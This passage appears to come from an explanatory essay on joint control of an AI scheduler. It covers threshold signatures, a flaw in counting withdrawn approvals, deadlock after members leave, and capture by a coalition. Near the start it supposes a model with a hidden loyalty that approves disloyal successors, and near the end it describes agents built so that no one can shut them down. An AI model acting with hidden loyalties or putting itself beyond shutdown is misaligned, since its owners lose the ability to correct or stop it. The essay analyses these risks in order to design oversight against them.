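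Risk also accumulates each time the model is replaced. Suppose each replacement has a 2% chance of introducing a hidden loyalty that the checks miss. After ten replacements, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If each model is the main judge of the next, one disloyal model can approve disloyal successors indefinitely. The members can prevent this by training and testing every model from scratch, so that a disloyal one lasts only until it is replaced.

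The five therefore repeat the whole procedure for each new scheduler, including fresh weights, inspected data, name-swapping tests and a 30-day parallel run. They need to inspect the data more carefully than before, because members will have learned to describe their jobs in ways the old model favoured.

A more capable model will find more gaps in the gateways' rules. The greater risk is that the members will give it a bigger job that the gateways can't check, such as negotiating with the power company or choosing new hardware. The members should give the model new powers only if they can check how it uses them.

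### Two members leave during a repair

In the third year, an engineer at B finds a flaw in both gateways. When a member withdraws its approval of an update, the gateways still count that approval. The two programs came from the same specification, and the formal proof didn't cover withdrawals. A year earlier, four members had approved an update, found a mistake in it and withdrawn their approval. Their signatures still exist, so someone could load the abandoned update and run it for up to a week before the members' regular checks caught it.

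The repair is ready, but D and E lose their funding and withdraw before the vote.

| Decision | Signatures needed | What A, B and C can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the controller | 2 | Any two can order it |
| Keep it running for another week | 3 | Possible only if all three send messages |
| Restart it | 3 | Possible only if all three agree |
| Install the repair | 4 | Nothing |
| Replace D and E on the list of members | 4 | Nothing |

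The controller is flawed, and it is now also fragile because it needs messages from all three remaining members. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that too few messages arrive is 27%, compared with 0.86% when there were five members. The three can't fix this by changing the membership, because that also needs four signatures.

The owners who want the repair need only one more signature, which either D or E could supply. If D and E bargain separately, each has a reason to ask for less than the other, but together they can demand a large share of what the repair is worth. Most of the update rules don't help. Consensus would require both signatures, an expiry date would only add a deadline, and an extension would keep the flawed version running.

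The five can prevent this deadlock by agreeing at the start that a departing member gets its machines back only after it signs a resignation. The resignation removes the member's key from the gateways' list and adjusts the threshold for changes according to a fixed table. The risks below use the same invented 10% rates as before.

| Members left | Signatures for a change | Corrupted members can act alone | Too few members available |
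|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

The repair then goes like this:

1. A and B stop the controller. The machines switch to the rota, which the flaw can't affect because the rota accepts no updates. The gateways continue to count votes.
2. D wants its machines back, so it signs its resignation. Four keys remain on the list, and a change now needs three signatures.
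3. A, B and C approve the repair, even if E never replies. E is still a member and hasn't signed, so the two-week wait applies, and the cluster runs on the rota in the meantime.
4. The three restart the controller and look for new members. If E resigns too, every change needs all three of them, which gives A a veto. They set themselves a deadline of six months to admit at least one replacement.

D and E might also both disappear without signing anything, for example in a bankruptcy. The five therefore give a notary in another country a key that can only confirm that a member has really gone. The gateways retire a silent member's key only after 90 days, with signatures from the notary and three members. If 30 days of silence were enough for removal, A could block D's and E's messages for a month and then need only B and C to change anything.

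If that also fails, A, B and C can go into the locked room, install new gateways and reinstall every machine. No threshold rule can stop people who control the building from starting again. This would amount to a second transfer, so they would have to repeat all the checks. D and E could sue if they thought the others had pushed them out.

### Capture by a coalition

Joint control can also fail even when every vote follows the rules. If B and C merge, one organisation holds two keys. It can then stop the controller or block any change on its own, and it needs only one ally to restart the controller. The articles therefore require merged members to give up one key. An informal alliance is harder to deal with because it has no official starting date, although a voting record in which three members always agree is a warning sign.

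Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad kind of capture, in which a state discovers a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the repair while everyone else remains bound. Any two members of the cluster could do this together, since two can block a change. The other three can respond by stopping the controller and using the rota until the two give in.

This danger is one reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement might be more stable if states only verify compliance and could abandon it at once than if chips enforce it. A state that cheats gains less if its rivals can quickly free themselves from the agreement too. Their argument relies on a simple model with two players, but it supports letting members of a joint system leave on reasonable terms, since members who can't leave are easier to exploit.

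### A controller without owners

The opposite failure is a system that nobody can change or stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) studies AI agents that come close to this, and uses the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the technology underneath an agent resists intervention by any single party.

Hu and Rong's hardest case is Spore.fun, a platform whose agents keep their keys in enclaves on a network of independently owned machines coordinated by programs on a blockchain. The agents issue their own digital tokens, control their own assets and can create new agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the developers can't shut an agent down or read its keys. Two other systems were only partly independent. Truth Terminal, an AI that ran a social media account and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from an investor, depended on a platform that could suspend it. Freysa made decisions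 that people couldn't override, but only about a pool of prize money.

Ordinary oversight needs someone who can obey an order. A court can't usefully order a cable company, a blockchain's operators or the owner of one machine to stop such an agent, because none of them controls it. Auditors can't inspect it either, since the enclave it runs in hides its workings. This protection is probably weaker than it sounds, because researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves with cheap equipment and physical access. The agents also still have to pay for computing power, so cutting off their money would hinder them.

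Hu and Rong define a system as having this kind of sovereignty when no one can in practice override it unilaterally. A well-run jointly owned controller also fits that definition, at least for changes. But a large enough group of its owners can still act, as long as the owners replace the members they lose.

Suppose each of the five members has a 5% chance per year of disappearing or permanently losing its key, and nobody replaces it or adjusts the thresholds. After three years, there is a 15% chance that fewer than four are left, so no one can change the controller. After ten years, the chance is 67%. In about half of those cases, three members remain and the controller keeps running, but nobody can repair it. In the rest, too few remain to send the weekly messages, and the controller stops.

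Stopping is the better outcome for the cluster because the machines fall back on the rota. A controller that ran a power grid or a hospital's equipment couldn't safely shut down when its owners stopped responding. Its owners would need a fallback that could run safely for months without them, and they would have to build and test it while enough of them remained to approve it.
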